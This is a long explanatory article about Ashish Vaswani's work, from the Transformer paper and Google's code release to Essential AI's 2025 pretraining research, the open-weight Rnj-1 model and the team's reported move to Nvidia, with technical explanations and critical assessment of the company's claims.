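# Ashish Vaswani's public views on open models and AI research at Essential AI

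## From the Transformer to Essential AI, 2017 to 2024

Ashish Vaswani is a computer scientist and one of the eight inventors of the Transformer, the neural network design that underlies ChatGPT and most other large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the design. They worked at Google at the time, and the company let anyone read the paper and use the code. Vaswani later led a startup, Essential AI, and from 2025 he argued as its chief executive that companies should publish how they train their models. His view draws attention partly because he helped invent the Transformer, which is perhaps the best-known case of a company giving away an AI research result that others, including competitors, then turned into products.

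*USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), written for the University of Southern California (USC), describes Vaswani's early career. Vaswani, who comes from India and grew up there and in the Middle East, was a doctoral student at USC from 2004 to 2014, supervised by David Chiang and Liang Huang. He worked on neural language models, which are networks that predict text, and helped show that they improved machine translation. Huang remembered him building a workstation with graphics processors (GPUs) in his office when few people in the field saw the point of them. In 2016 Vaswani joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. He told Dawson he had been looking for "a universal model", a single network that could combine text, images and other kinds of data.

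### How the Transformer works

The leading translation systems of the time were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers that represents everything read so far. Each update depends on the previous one, so a sentence of n words takes n steps in sequence, and much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work goes unused. Information about the first word also has to be preserved through every later update.

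In the Google blog post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), another of the inventors, gave the example of a person who arrives at "the bank" after crossing the river. A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine what "bank" means. The Transformer uses an operation called self-attention, which relates all pairs of words directly in a single step, including these two.

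The calculation starts with three vectors (lists of numbers) for each word: a query, a key and a value. The network computes all three from the word's current representation, using matrices that it learned in training. Stacking the vectors of all n words as rows gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Kᵀ is K with its rows turned into columns, so QKᵀ is an n-by-n table of the dot products of every query with every key. A high number means a close match. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each word a weighted average of all the values. In the new representation of "bank", the value for "river" can carry a much larger weight than the value for "the".

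The remaining symbol, d_k, is the number of entries in a query or key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Large scores make the softmax put nearly all its weight on one word, which makes the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network, almost vanish. Dividing the scores by √d_k brings their variance back to 1.

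A single average blurs information from different words, so Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer of their standard model. Each head had its own 64-entry queries, keys and values. They also added a signal for each word's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.

The arithmetic in a self-attention layer grows with n²·d, where n is the number of words in the text and d is the size of each word's representation. In a recurrent layer it grows with n·d². For a sentence of 30 words and the standard model's d of 512, self-attention needs roughly one seventeenth as much arithmetic. The advantage disappears once n exceeds d, and researchers have worked ever since on reducing the computation that long texts require.

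Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation, scoring it by BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Their large model scored 28.4 from English to German, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier result, which came from several networks combined. From English to French they reported 41.8, although the proceedings version of *Attention Is All You Need* has 41.0. Only the higher figure beats the best earlier combination of networks, which scored 41.29.

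Training the large model took three and a half days on eight GPUs. Multiplying the time by the number of chips and their estimated speed gave about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, around a fiftieth of what the best earlier French translation system had needed. For German, a single-network version of Google's previous system had used the same number of operations as the large Transformer but scored only 24.6. The standard Transformer trained in twelve hours with a seventh as many operations, and its score of 27.3 still beat every earlier German result.

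The eight authors wrote in a footnote that they had contributed equally and were listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models, and Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. Later profiles have often ranked Vaswani above the others. Dawson called him the paper's first author, which is true only of the printed order. NVIDIA called him the lead author in its account of a 2024 event, which is inconsistent with the footnote.

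### What Google released, and what "open" means

In April 2017, two months before the Transformer paper, Goldie and Britz (2017) wrote in Google's *Introducing tf-seq2seq* that the company's previous translation system had limited impact because outside researchers could not get the software for training such models. Google made the Transformer's code public. In the same month as the paper, Kaiser (2017) announced the Tensor2Tensor code library in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*. The library contained the Transformer, several rival designs, the training settings that had worked best, and scripts for preparing standard public datasets. Its thirteen credited contributors included Vaswani and six of the paper's seven other authors.

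The code was useful because training took little computing power. Kaiser reported that a small Transformer scored 24.9 on English to German translation after one day on a single GPU. Google's previous system had needed 96 GPUs for a day to reach 24.6. A student could now come close to the best published results on a desktop machine, so it is hard to say how much of the Transformer's spread came from Google's openness and how much from the design's modest computing needs.

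"Open" can mean different things in AI, and Vaswani's later argument depends on the differences. A published paper describes an idea and gives some evidence for it. Readers with the skill, data and hardware can rebuild the system, but the paper doesn't include a model they can run. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a network acquires in training. Anyone can download them, run the model and adapt it, but users may not know which texts it was trained on and cannot repeat the training. The developers of a fully open model also release the training data, the code and usually the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outside researchers can then trace when an ability appeared, or change the data and train the model again.

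In 2017 Google released a paper, code and recipes, a combination that does not exactly fit any of these descriptions. Uszkoreit invited readers to train their own Transformers with a few commands. The lack of ready-made weights is a small inconvenience when training takes a day. By late 2023 Vaswani was telling students that a large Transformer was in effect a data centre, with potentially tens of thousands of GPUs. Very few readers of a paper about such a model could train one themselves.

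Other researchers took up the design quickly. They had cited the paper more than 60,000 times by March 2023, according to Dawson, and more than 100,000 times a year later, according to NVIDIA. OpenAI, a competitor of Google, used a variant of the design for ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *Attention is All You Need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC* also listed AlphaFold, the protein-structure system of Google's sister company DeepMind, among the design's descendants. This is a strong precedent for publishing research, though a company deciding whether to publish its next discovery could see ChatGPT as a reason not to.

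Part of the benefit was that other researchers improved the Transformer's design. In a November 2023 lecture for Stanford's CS25 course, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Transformer*, Vaswani reviewed the changes that had lasted. His team had encoded word positions with sine and cosine waves, hoping the network would learn from them how far apart two words were. "But that didn't happen," he said. Rotary encoding, a later method, achieved this by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. He called it a genuine improvement that would stay. He gave similar credit to FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that avoids writing the large table of scores to a GPU's slower memory.

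### Vaswani's view of the design in 2023 and 2024

By Vaswani's account, the Transformer was also a partial failure. The team had wanted a network that would read a whole sentence at once and write the whole translation at once, refining all the words together over several rounds. He described this goal at Stanford and at the ScaleUp:AI conference in October 2023, which Insight Partners' *What's around the corner* (2024) summarised. Only the reading half worked, and the published Transformer still writes one word at a time.

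He told the Stanford students that this was difficult because each word a model chooses narrows down what can sensibly follow. If a phrase could become either "many thanks" or "thank you", a model that picks both words independently may produce "many you". Writing from left to right avoids this, because every choice is settled before the next one. A model without a fixed order has to learn both which words to choose and in which order to settle them, which proved too hard. The team tried a compromise, in which the model first wrote a sequence of abstract codes one by one and then filled in all the words at once. It worked to a degree, but only with simplified training data, and it was of little practical use. A more modest method, speculative decoding, did catch on. It uses a small, fast model to draft text and a large one to check it.

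Much of the rest depended on hardware. The team chose dot products for comparing words largely because a GPU can compute them as one matrix multiplication, for which fast software already existed. Vaswani advised, "You should make physics your friend," and used the same reasoning to explain why many clever later schemes had failed. Some researchers had tried to predict which words were relevant to each other and skip the remaining comparisons. This reduced the arithmetic, but the time saved was lost to moving data in and out of memory. Simpler schemes that compare each word only with its neighbours survived.

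In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Vaswani said that the Transformer improved more predictably with scale than any existing rival, but that a future design might do better, and that better data alone could perhaps bring a twofold gain. He expected later designs to keep self-attention. He also suggested that students might do well to work on something else, because the field was "like Burning Man right now. Everybody's going to the same party." His co-author Aidan Gomez went further in March 2024, saying on a panel with Vaswani that the world needs something better than the Transformer, according to VentureBeat.

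He had said little about openness by then. At ScaleUp:AI, he said outside contributors could help most with data, because so little was known about it, but he did not call on companies to publish more. The session also touched on the need for a community-written manual for training an open model.

### Adept and Essential AI

Vaswani left Google in 2021 and co-founded Adept, a startup that built AI agents to operate software, according to his RAISE Summit conference biography. He soon left to start Essential AI with Niki Parmar, a co-author of the Transformer paper whom he had met at USC. Essential AI gives 2023 as its founding year and came out of stealth that December with $56.5 million in new funding. March Capital led the round, joined by Google, AMD and Nvidia, which his team would reportedly join in 2026. Including an earlier $8.3 million round led by Thrive Capital, the company had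 raised nearly $65 million.

Essential AI first planned to sell automation to businesses under the name "Enterprise Brain". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $56.5M round for Essential AI Labs* (2023) described the intended customers as data scientists, business staff who wanted to query data without technical training, and financial analysts who could cover more companies with the software's help. Vaswani told the Stanford audience that companies were full of "dark knowledge" that very few employees had both the access and the skill to query. Essential AI planned to start with that problem and then move on to other office work.

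He also had a research reason for selling products. He expected the next set of capabilities to come from people using the models, because a company that controls both the model and the product can see where the model falls short, collect the feedback it needs and train again. That is an argument for keeping the whole system inside one firm, though he added that researchers could still do important work with small models and no product. The funding announcement contained nothing about publishing research or releasing models. Vaswani did not make open work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, the company's public cause until 2025.

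## 2025: the case for publishing pretraining research

Essential AI later said it had decided in February 2025 to put research before products. This was a change from 2023, when Vaswani told Stanford students that products would supply the feedback needed to improve the models. Between April and June 2025, the company published three papers on pretraining, which covered how models learn to correct mistakes, a more efficient way to train them, and a huge labelled collection of web text. Vaswani also began to argue publicly that AI companies should share such work.

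### What Vaswani argued

In June 2025 Vaswani told the *Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper, that a lack of collaboration could widen inequality in AI capabilities, according to Telecom Live's *We would like to be DeepSeek in the West*, which carried the opening of the interview. He favoured open work on frontier models, the most capable of their time, so that others could inspect and build on them. *Lessons from Ashish Vaswani*, an undated digest of his talks and interviews, adds that he presented openness as a strategy, not a guarantee against inequality. That caution makes sense, because people who cannot afford the chips can do little with a published training method.

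He made a second argument on a podcast by the chipmaker AMD, an investor in Essential AI. He said that publishing research lets other people take an idea further than its inventors could. His example was the Transformer, which outsiders have kept improving since 2017. He worried that keeping advances secret would slow everyone's progress, and Essential AI makes the same complaint on its website. The slowdown is hard to measure because outsiders don't know what companies have kept secret.

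Vaswani also told the *Economic Times* that the pressure to make money from AI models was "difficult to ignore" and might lead companies to give long-term research less priority. He wanted them to keep making long-term bets while running a sustainable business. But commercial success can also pay for such research, as the Transformer came from a company with enormous revenue. The pressure was probably greater for a startup like his, which had just made its products a lower priority.

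In the same interview, he criticized scaling, saying that an AI race can push companies to enlarge established designs and neglect riskier ideas. Bloomberg ran a feature on the theme in September 2025, headlined *Ex-Googler Who Sparked AI Boom Fears Progress Is Plateauing*. Models kept improving quickly through 2026, but his complaint about neglected ideas doesn't depend on a plateau, since a field can advance fast along one path and still miss a better one.

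Other prominent researchers said similar things that autumn. Llion Jones, another of the Transformer's inventors, told the TED AI conference in October that research had become dangerously narrow, according to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*. In November, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and predicted that another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

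Openness does not necessarily lead to a variety of model designs. Google's release of the Transformer helped a single design dominate the field. Essential AI's 2025 papers kept to that design, covering how Transformers learn, what text to train them on and how to train them efficiently. We can therefore learn more from them about Vaswani's case for sharing research than about his call for alternatives to the Transformer.

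### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

On the AMD podcast, Vaswani offered the working hypothesis that a model acquires much of its ability in pretraining and that reinforcement learning then amplifies what is already there. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If he is right, open research on pretraining gives outsiders most of what they need to build a strong model, but if reinforcement learning creates important abilities of its own, they also need to know how companies do it.

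DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning gives rise to behaviours such as reflection, in which a model re-examines earlier reasoning. Essential AI quoted this claim at the start of *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) and tested whether reflection already appears during pretraining.

The researchers built six tests from existing collections of questions on maths, code, logic and general knowledge. For each question they took a correct chain of reasoning and altered it, usually by asking a strong model to introduce small errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, that led to a wrong answer. They checked that the text didn't reveal that the errors were planted. Then they added the word "Wait" and let the model under test continue. They counted a right answer as a recovery from the planted error.

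They also tested models on their own mistakes. They kept only the questions that every saved version of a model had got wrong, gave the model its failed reasoning and again added "Wait". In one example, a model had to find the input that would make a short program produce a given output. The program reversed the order of two words, but the model's first answer left them in the same order. After "Wait", it wrote that it thought it had got the answer wrong and swapped the words.

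To see when this skill developed, the researchers ran the tests on 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They estimated the computation used to train each checkpoint as 6nt, where n is the number of parameters and t is the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on. They then calculated the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of that figure, where 1 means a perfect straight-line rise and 0 means no straight-line trend.

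| Test | Correlation, planted errors | Correlation, own errors | Checkpoints that fixed at least one of their own errors (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 0.73 | 0.44 | 35 |
| CruxEval, predicting inputs (code) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 21 |
| CruxEval, predicting outputs (code) | 0.72 | 0.38 | 22 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.84 | 0.26 | 28 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (corrected GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.32 | 26 |
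| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 22 |

Models clearly got better at recovering from planted errors as pretraining went on. Early in pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual 4 trillion, wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its count. In 231 of the 240 combinations of test and checkpoint, the model recovered at least once. That is a low bar, since the largest test had 9,070 questions.

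The results are weaker for models' own errors, with an average correlation of about 0.36, compared with 0.76 for planted errors. Essential AI wrote that models showed some ability to correct themselves in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but this is the share of combinations with at least one success (154 of 240). The share of individual attempts that succeeded could be much lower. The researchers had chosen the hardest cases, though, using questions that every checkpoint had already failed.

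A larger problem is that the study counts every correct answer as reflection. A model might ignore the faulty reasoning and solve the problem from scratch, and almost any skill improves with more pretraining. The researchers partly addressed this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, identify answers that openly acknowledged a mistake. According to human judgements, at least 95% of the answers it flagged did so, though it missed between 24% and 39% of the real cases. Nearly all the improvement on the two school maths tests came from answers that openly acknowledged an error, but much of the improvement on TriviaQA did not, probably because a model that knows a fact can give it without reasoning.

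The word "Wait" is also a strong hint. In ordinary writing it often comes just before a correction, and a model trained to continue text will learn that. The researchers tried removing the hint, and accuracy still rose with pretraining. They also tried a blunter one, "Wait, I made a mistake", which raised accuracy a great deal. Performance with "Wait" alone fell between the two and followed a simple formula:

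accuracy with "Wait" = e × (accuracy with the blunt hint) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no hint)

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly notes an error, and the no-hint accuracy counts only answers in which it doesn't. If a model notes errors half the time and scores 60% with the blunt hint and 20% with none, the formula gives 40%. More pretraining raised e, so the models increasingly treated "Wait" as if someone had told them about the mistake. In the 32-billion-parameter model, later checkpoints also needed fewer words to solve the same number of problems.

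This is good evidence that reflection does not first appear in reinforcement learning, at least for OLMo-2. It is much weaker evidence for Vaswani's full hypothesis, because the researchers did not apply reinforcement learning to any of the checkpoints, so they could not measure what it adds. DeepSeek could still be right that reinforcement learning turns occasional reflection into a dependable skill, especially when a model reflects on its own errors, where pretraining alone brought less improvement. Essential AI suggested that a model needs a certain amount of reflection from pretraining before later training can make it a strong reasoner, but left the question open. Researchers could test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and comparing the results.

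The study makes a stronger case for openness than for its hypothesis. Essential AI's researchers used checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had trained and published. They also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that larger models recovered from planted errors more often. With Qwen they could compare finished models of different sizes, but they could not follow one model through its training. AMD, whose chips ran the experiments, noted in *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* (2025) that the study used openly available models.

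### Sorting 24 trillion tokens of web text

The reflection researchers were surprised that models learned from ordinary web pages to notice their own errors, and proposed finding out which kinds of text encourage this. That requires knowing what is in the training data. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (June 2025), Essential AI complained that developers of open-weight models rarely disclose what their training data contains, which makes the models harder to reproduce or audit. The company released 24 trillion tokens of text from 23.6 billion web pages, with every page labeled.

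The pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each page has a label in twelve categories:

- **Subject:** three levels of detail, for example science, then mathematics, then algebra.
- **Thinking involved:** the mental effort the page requires and how abstract its content is.
- **Type of page:** one broad label and one finer label.
- **Quality:** depth of reasoning, the education level of the intended reader, and technical correctness.
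- **Extraction problems:** leftover web code and missing content.

A page that fits two labels can have both. Someone who wants chemistry pages with careful reasoning can now select them with a short database query, instead of training a program to recognise chemistry and running it over hundreds of millions of pages.

Labelling the whole collection with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much computing time, about 4.5 million chip-hours. Essential AI instead had it label 104.6 million pages, then used a sample of those labels to train a model with half a billion parameters that worked about 50 times faster. The small model labelled the whole collection in about a week on 512 AMD chips, or roughly 90,000 chip-hours.

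To check the labels, the researchers compared them with those of two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is how often two labellers agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two labellers counted as agreeing if they shared either a first or a second label. The large Qwen model averaged 0.74, and the small model stayed within 3% of it. Agreement was high on broad subject (0.88 on a random sample) but only 0.52 on technical correctness. Since the reference labels also came from AI models, a high score doesn't rule out mistakes the models share.

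The labels work very well for finding pages on a subject. The "mathematics" label alone picked out 98.0% of the pages from a set of hand-checked maths sites while keeping only 0.5% of the whole sample. A simple text classifier had to keep 47.9% of the sample to find about as many.

The researchers then tested whether the selected text made better models. They trained models of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of either general text or a mix of text and code, followed by 80 billion tokens chosen to suit each subject. They reported that the selections did 8.0% worse than the best open web dataset in maths, but 14.3% better in web code, 24.5% better in science and engineering and 8.6% better in medicine.

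Essential AI credited these results to "nothing more than SQL-style filters", meaning simple database queries, but the selections behind all four figures also used a quality classifier from another research group. On the science and engineering test, the score was 27.7% with text chosen using that classifier alone, 29.1% using the labels alone, and 34.5% using both. The gain in code was limited to questions about computer science, where the score rose from 32.0% to 47.0%. Scores for writing code stayed within the margin of error.

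So the labels were most useful when combined with other people's tools. That supports Vaswani's argument about shared research, since Essential AI could use a public web archive, a downloadable Chinese model and published classifiers, and then add something others could use.

### The Muon study

The May paper, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), is about the optimiser, the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of text. The usual choice is AdamW, which adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each matrix of weights as a whole.

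The gradient G is a matrix that shows how the loss, the model's prediction error, responds to each weight. Singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with its own strength:

G = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains their strengths. Muon sets all the strengths to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. This stops a few strong directions from dominating the update. Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, a series of matrix multiplications that brings the strengths to between roughly 0.7 and 1.3.

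Essential AI's version has three steps:

M_t = G_t + βM_{t−1}

O_t = NewtonSchulz(G_t + βM_t)

W_{t+1} = W_t − η(0.2√n · O_t + λW_t)

The first keeps a running total of past gradients, which fade at a rate set by β. The second evens out the strengths. The third changes the weights W by an amount that depends on the learning rate η, and λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The factor 0.2√n, where n is the longer side of the matrix, comes from Liu and colleagues (2025). A typical entry of O_t is about 1/√n, so the factor brings it to 0.2, about the size of a normal AdamW change, and the two optimisers can then use the same settings. Muon also needs less memory because it stores one running quantity per weight, while AdamW stores two.

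Liu and colleagues had already shown that Muon needs less computation than AdamW. Essential AI tested whether it also helps developers finish training sooner by using more chips. More chips usually mean larger batches, and beyond a certain size, each extra token in a batch improves the model less. The researchers trained models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. With the same number of chips, Muon reached the same loss sooner than AdamW on both web text and Python code.

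To find out why, they divided the number of tokens AdamW needed by the number Muon needed. In tests with a billion-parameter model, the ratio stayed above 1 and did not fall as batches grew. Overall, Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW.

The paper also addresses how much computation it takes to choose settings such as the learning rate. Trying 64 combinations on the largest model in this part of the study, with 3.7 billion parameters, would have taken nearly 820,000 chip-hours. Essential AI instead tried many combinations on a narrow model, then doubled the width several times and tested fewer combinations each time. This relied on muP, an existing method for carrying settings from small models to larger ones, which the researchers showed works with Muon. They called the computation needed for tuning "near-negligible", but by their analysis the final training run could account for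 as little as 20% of the total, depending on how certain the developer wants to be.

The comparison with AdamW stopped at 4 billion parameters, so recommending Muon for "industry-scale" training was an extrapolation. The comparison also measured only loss. According to *Lessons from Ashish Vaswani*, *Scale Efficiently*, an earlier study he co-authored, had found that a good score on predicting text could be a misleading guide to how well a model does its eventual task. A 10–15% saving in tokens is valuable, but it does not by itself show that the resulting model will be more useful.

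Other researchers have continued to develop Muon. *Muon$^p$* (June 2026) explores fractional powers of the strengths, whereas standard Muon in effect raises them all to the power of zero. It cites Essential AI's study alongside other work from 2025, including an adaptive version of Muon and a mathematical analysis of how it converges. The citation shows that the study reached people working on the same problem, but they could have built on Jordan and colleagues' original method without it. Essential AI's own use of published work is easier to trace. It took the optimiser from Jordan and colleagues and the scaling factor from Liu and colleagues, and within months it answered a question Liu and colleagues had left open, whether muP works with Muon.

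## Rnj-1, American open models and the move to Nvidia, December 2025 to December 2026

Essential AI's 2025 papers depended on models that other organisations had trained. In December 2025 the company released its own language model, Rnj-1 (pronounced "range-1"), named after the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Vaswani used the release to argue for American open models as well as for openness in general. About six months later, he and his team had reportedly joined Nvidia.

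### Wide access and American strength

The *Economic Times* headlined its June 2025 interview "We would like to be DeepSeek in the West", and Telecom Live reproduced the line and attributed it to Vaswani. DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention that January by publishing the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model. The comparison suggests that Vaswani wanted Essential AI, as a Western company, to compete on quality while giving its model away.

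Vaswani was more explicit in December, when he wrote in the Rnj-1 announcement on Essential AI's website that both the progress of AI and its "equitable diffusion" depend on open development. He added that in the United States "a few stalwarts of open-source AI" were protecting its future. The news site Aigazine quoted the company's aim of making American open-source AI "at par with the best in the world".

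The argument for wide access is about who can use AI and learn how it works, so the developer's nationality matters little. A student in Nairobi can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one, and Essential AI itself had used Qwen2.5 to label its collection of web pages. Every strong Chinese release is therefore good news for wide access, though someone concerned with American strength would see it as a sign that the country is falling behind.

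The two aims are compatible if the remedy is to release more American models, which gives users more choice, but they would conflict over measures that restrict Chinese developers. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, noted that the United States had been closing the routes used to smuggle advanced chips to China. Such controls may protect an American lead, but they could also mean fewer good open models worldwide. In the Rnj-1 announcement, Vaswani praised American developers and did not ask for limits on Chinese ones.

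One connection between the aims is concern about dependence. If most strong open models come from one country, its companies or government could stop releasing them. That concern applies to American suppliers too. The AI newsletter The Batch opened its issue *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* with a letter about recent decisions by the US government and Anthropic to restrict what others could do with frontier models. Its author thought these decisions were pushing businesses and governments to seek AI that nobody else could cut off. Users outside both countries would be safest getting open models from several places.

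Vaswani had good reason to call the American field of open models thin. When Nvidia released a Nemotron 3 model, another issue of the newsletter, *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, called it the first leading open-weight model from the United States since the previous year. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by some months.

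### How Essential AI trained Rnj-1

Essential AI's Rnj-1 has 8.3 billion parameters, according to the technical description that accompanies the model. Its design closely follows Google's Gemma 3, a Transformer, except that every layer in Rnj-1 can relate each word to all the earlier text in the input. Vaswani had complained that the field neglects riskier ideas, but his company's first model was conventional.

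After pretraining Rnj-1, Essential AI trained it further on longer texts, which raised the amount it can read at once from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The company then fine-tuned the model on example answers to produce a second version, Rnj-1 Instruct, which follows instructions.

| Stage | Tokens | Tokens per batch | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 trillion | 18 million | 4.2 × 10²³ |
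| Training on longer texts | 380 billion | 24 million | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 150 billion | 16 million | 7.5 × 10²¹ |

The last column uses the same rule, 6nt, that Essential AI applied in its reflection study. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training works out how to correct it. For pretraining, this gives

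6 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ operations,

or about 18,000 times the computation that Vaswani and colleagues reported for their large Transformer in 2017.

Essential AI used Muon, the optimiser it had studied in May 2025, at every stage of Rnj-1's training. Rnj-1 is twice as large as the biggest model in that study, and its pretraining batches were slightly bigger. The training therefore showed that Muon works at this scale, but measuring how much computation it saved would have required training a second Rnj-1 with AdamW.

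Fine-tuning used less than 2% of the tokens, and the description of the training doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Essential AI wrote that it had deliberately limited post-training so that other developers could specialise the model. This matches Vaswani's hypothesis that a model acquires most of its ability in pretraining. To indicate untapped potential, the company reported how often at least one of two, four or eight attempts at a problem succeeded. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries has some of the necessary skill, and further training might make it reliable. In everyday use, though, someone still has to work out which answer is right.

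Some of Rnj-1's ability may come from other companies' models, so it is not a clean test of the hypothesis. Essential AI said that Rnj-1 sometimes confuses itself with models from other providers, possibly because its training text mentions those models and contains their output. The company also warned that the model tends to write code even when the task doesn't call for any, and that it had not optimised the model for recalling facts.

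### What the company released

Essential AI published the weights of both versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It also provided a compressed copy that runs on a laptop. The Rundown AI, a news and reference site, recommends calling Rnj-1 "open-weight" because the release does not include the full training data or training process.

Essential AI had itself criticised other developers in *Essential-Web v1.0* for not disclosing their training data. The company deserves some credit for publishing its web collection and its Muon study, which reveal much about its methods. Outsiders still cannot repeat Rnj-1's training or check exactly what data it was trained on. They also could not rerun the reflection study on it, because they would need checkpoints from throughout its training.

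The *Rnj 1 Instruct* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, has listed no provider since 23 July 2026. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run the model, whereas customers of a closed model lose access when its owner withdraws it.

### 104 tasks out of 500

Essential AI gave the most prominence to Rnj-1 Instruct's result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and its solution counts only if it passes the project's tests. Rnj-1 Instruct solved 104 of the problems (20.8%) using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands in a terminal.

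In Essential AI's own tests, Qwen 3 8B, a model of almost the same size, scored 4.5%, or 22 to 23 tasks. Rnj-1 solved between four and five times as many, less than the tenfold difference implied by the company's description of it as "an order of magnitude stronger" than comparable models. The company had switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. That is a fair way to compare models that answer directly, but it may underestimate how well Qwen can perform for its users. Rnj-1's more impressive result was beating Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an older coding model with nearly four times as many parameters, using the same program.

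Aigazine also listed strong results on shorter programming exercises, including 83.5% on HumanEval+, where the model writes single functions. The gap between that score and 20.8% shows how much harder it is to find and fix a fault in a large project than to write a small piece of code from a description.

These were good results for a small model in December 2025. A year later, the best closed models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the leading open models solved far more than a fifth of SWE-bench Verified.

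Size explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as Rnj-1. In August 2026, Reuters cited a report by The Information that Nvidia was planning a model with 1 trillion parameters (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, 2026). If such a model used every parameter for each token, pretraining it on Rnj-1's 8.4 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 120 times as many as Rnj-1 needed. Very large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the figure, but their developers may also train them on more text. Either way, Essential AI had released a useful small model but was far from being a Western DeepSeek.

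### How the company meant to earn money

Vaswani had told the Indian newspaper Mint in June 2025 that Essential AI planned to build the best models in particular fields, starting with coding and STEM, and that large clients "will license our models to build applications on" (Das, 2025, *AI's Transformer Brain Vaswani to Build India Team*). He was visiting India for the first time in 16 years to look for clients, access to GPUs and a local investor, and he wanted to set up a team there.

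Rnj-1, a small model that specialises in code and science, followed the technical part of this plan. The release is harder to reconcile with the commercial part, because the Apache 2.0 licence let large clients download Rnj-1, adapt it and build products on it without paying Essential AI. The company could still have charged for customised versions or technical help, but any competent firm could sell those too. It could also have kept later models private and charged for them, but that would have meant withholding the kind of work Vaswani wanted companies to share.

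DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a successful hedge fund. Essential AI had raised nearly $65 million in total and had no comparable source of income, so it faced the commercial pressure Vaswani had described while it gave away its main product.

### The team's move to Nvidia

Sharon Goldman, an AI reporter at Fortune, reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had quietly acquired the Essential AI team. She wrote in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* that Vaswani would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. The deal was an acqui-hire, in which a company hires a startup's staff and may or may not buy the startup itself.

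Goldman relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not announce the deal. The price, the number of people who moved and what happened to Essential AI's technology are unknown. Vaswani is not known to have explained the deal in public, so his reasons for accepting it are guesswork. Nvidia could offer him far more chips and a budget for open models that did not depend on selling licences, but Essential AI may simply have been running short of money.

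One of Goldman's sources said that "taking Ashish/Essential away from AMD was also a motivator". AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, had invested in Essential AI, which depended on AMD's hardware. The motive is plausible because AMD had presented the reflection study as proof of what its MI300X chips could do, and an inventor of the Transformer was especially good publicity for them. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Nvidia had a simpler reason to hire the team, since it was recruiting heavily for Nemotron.

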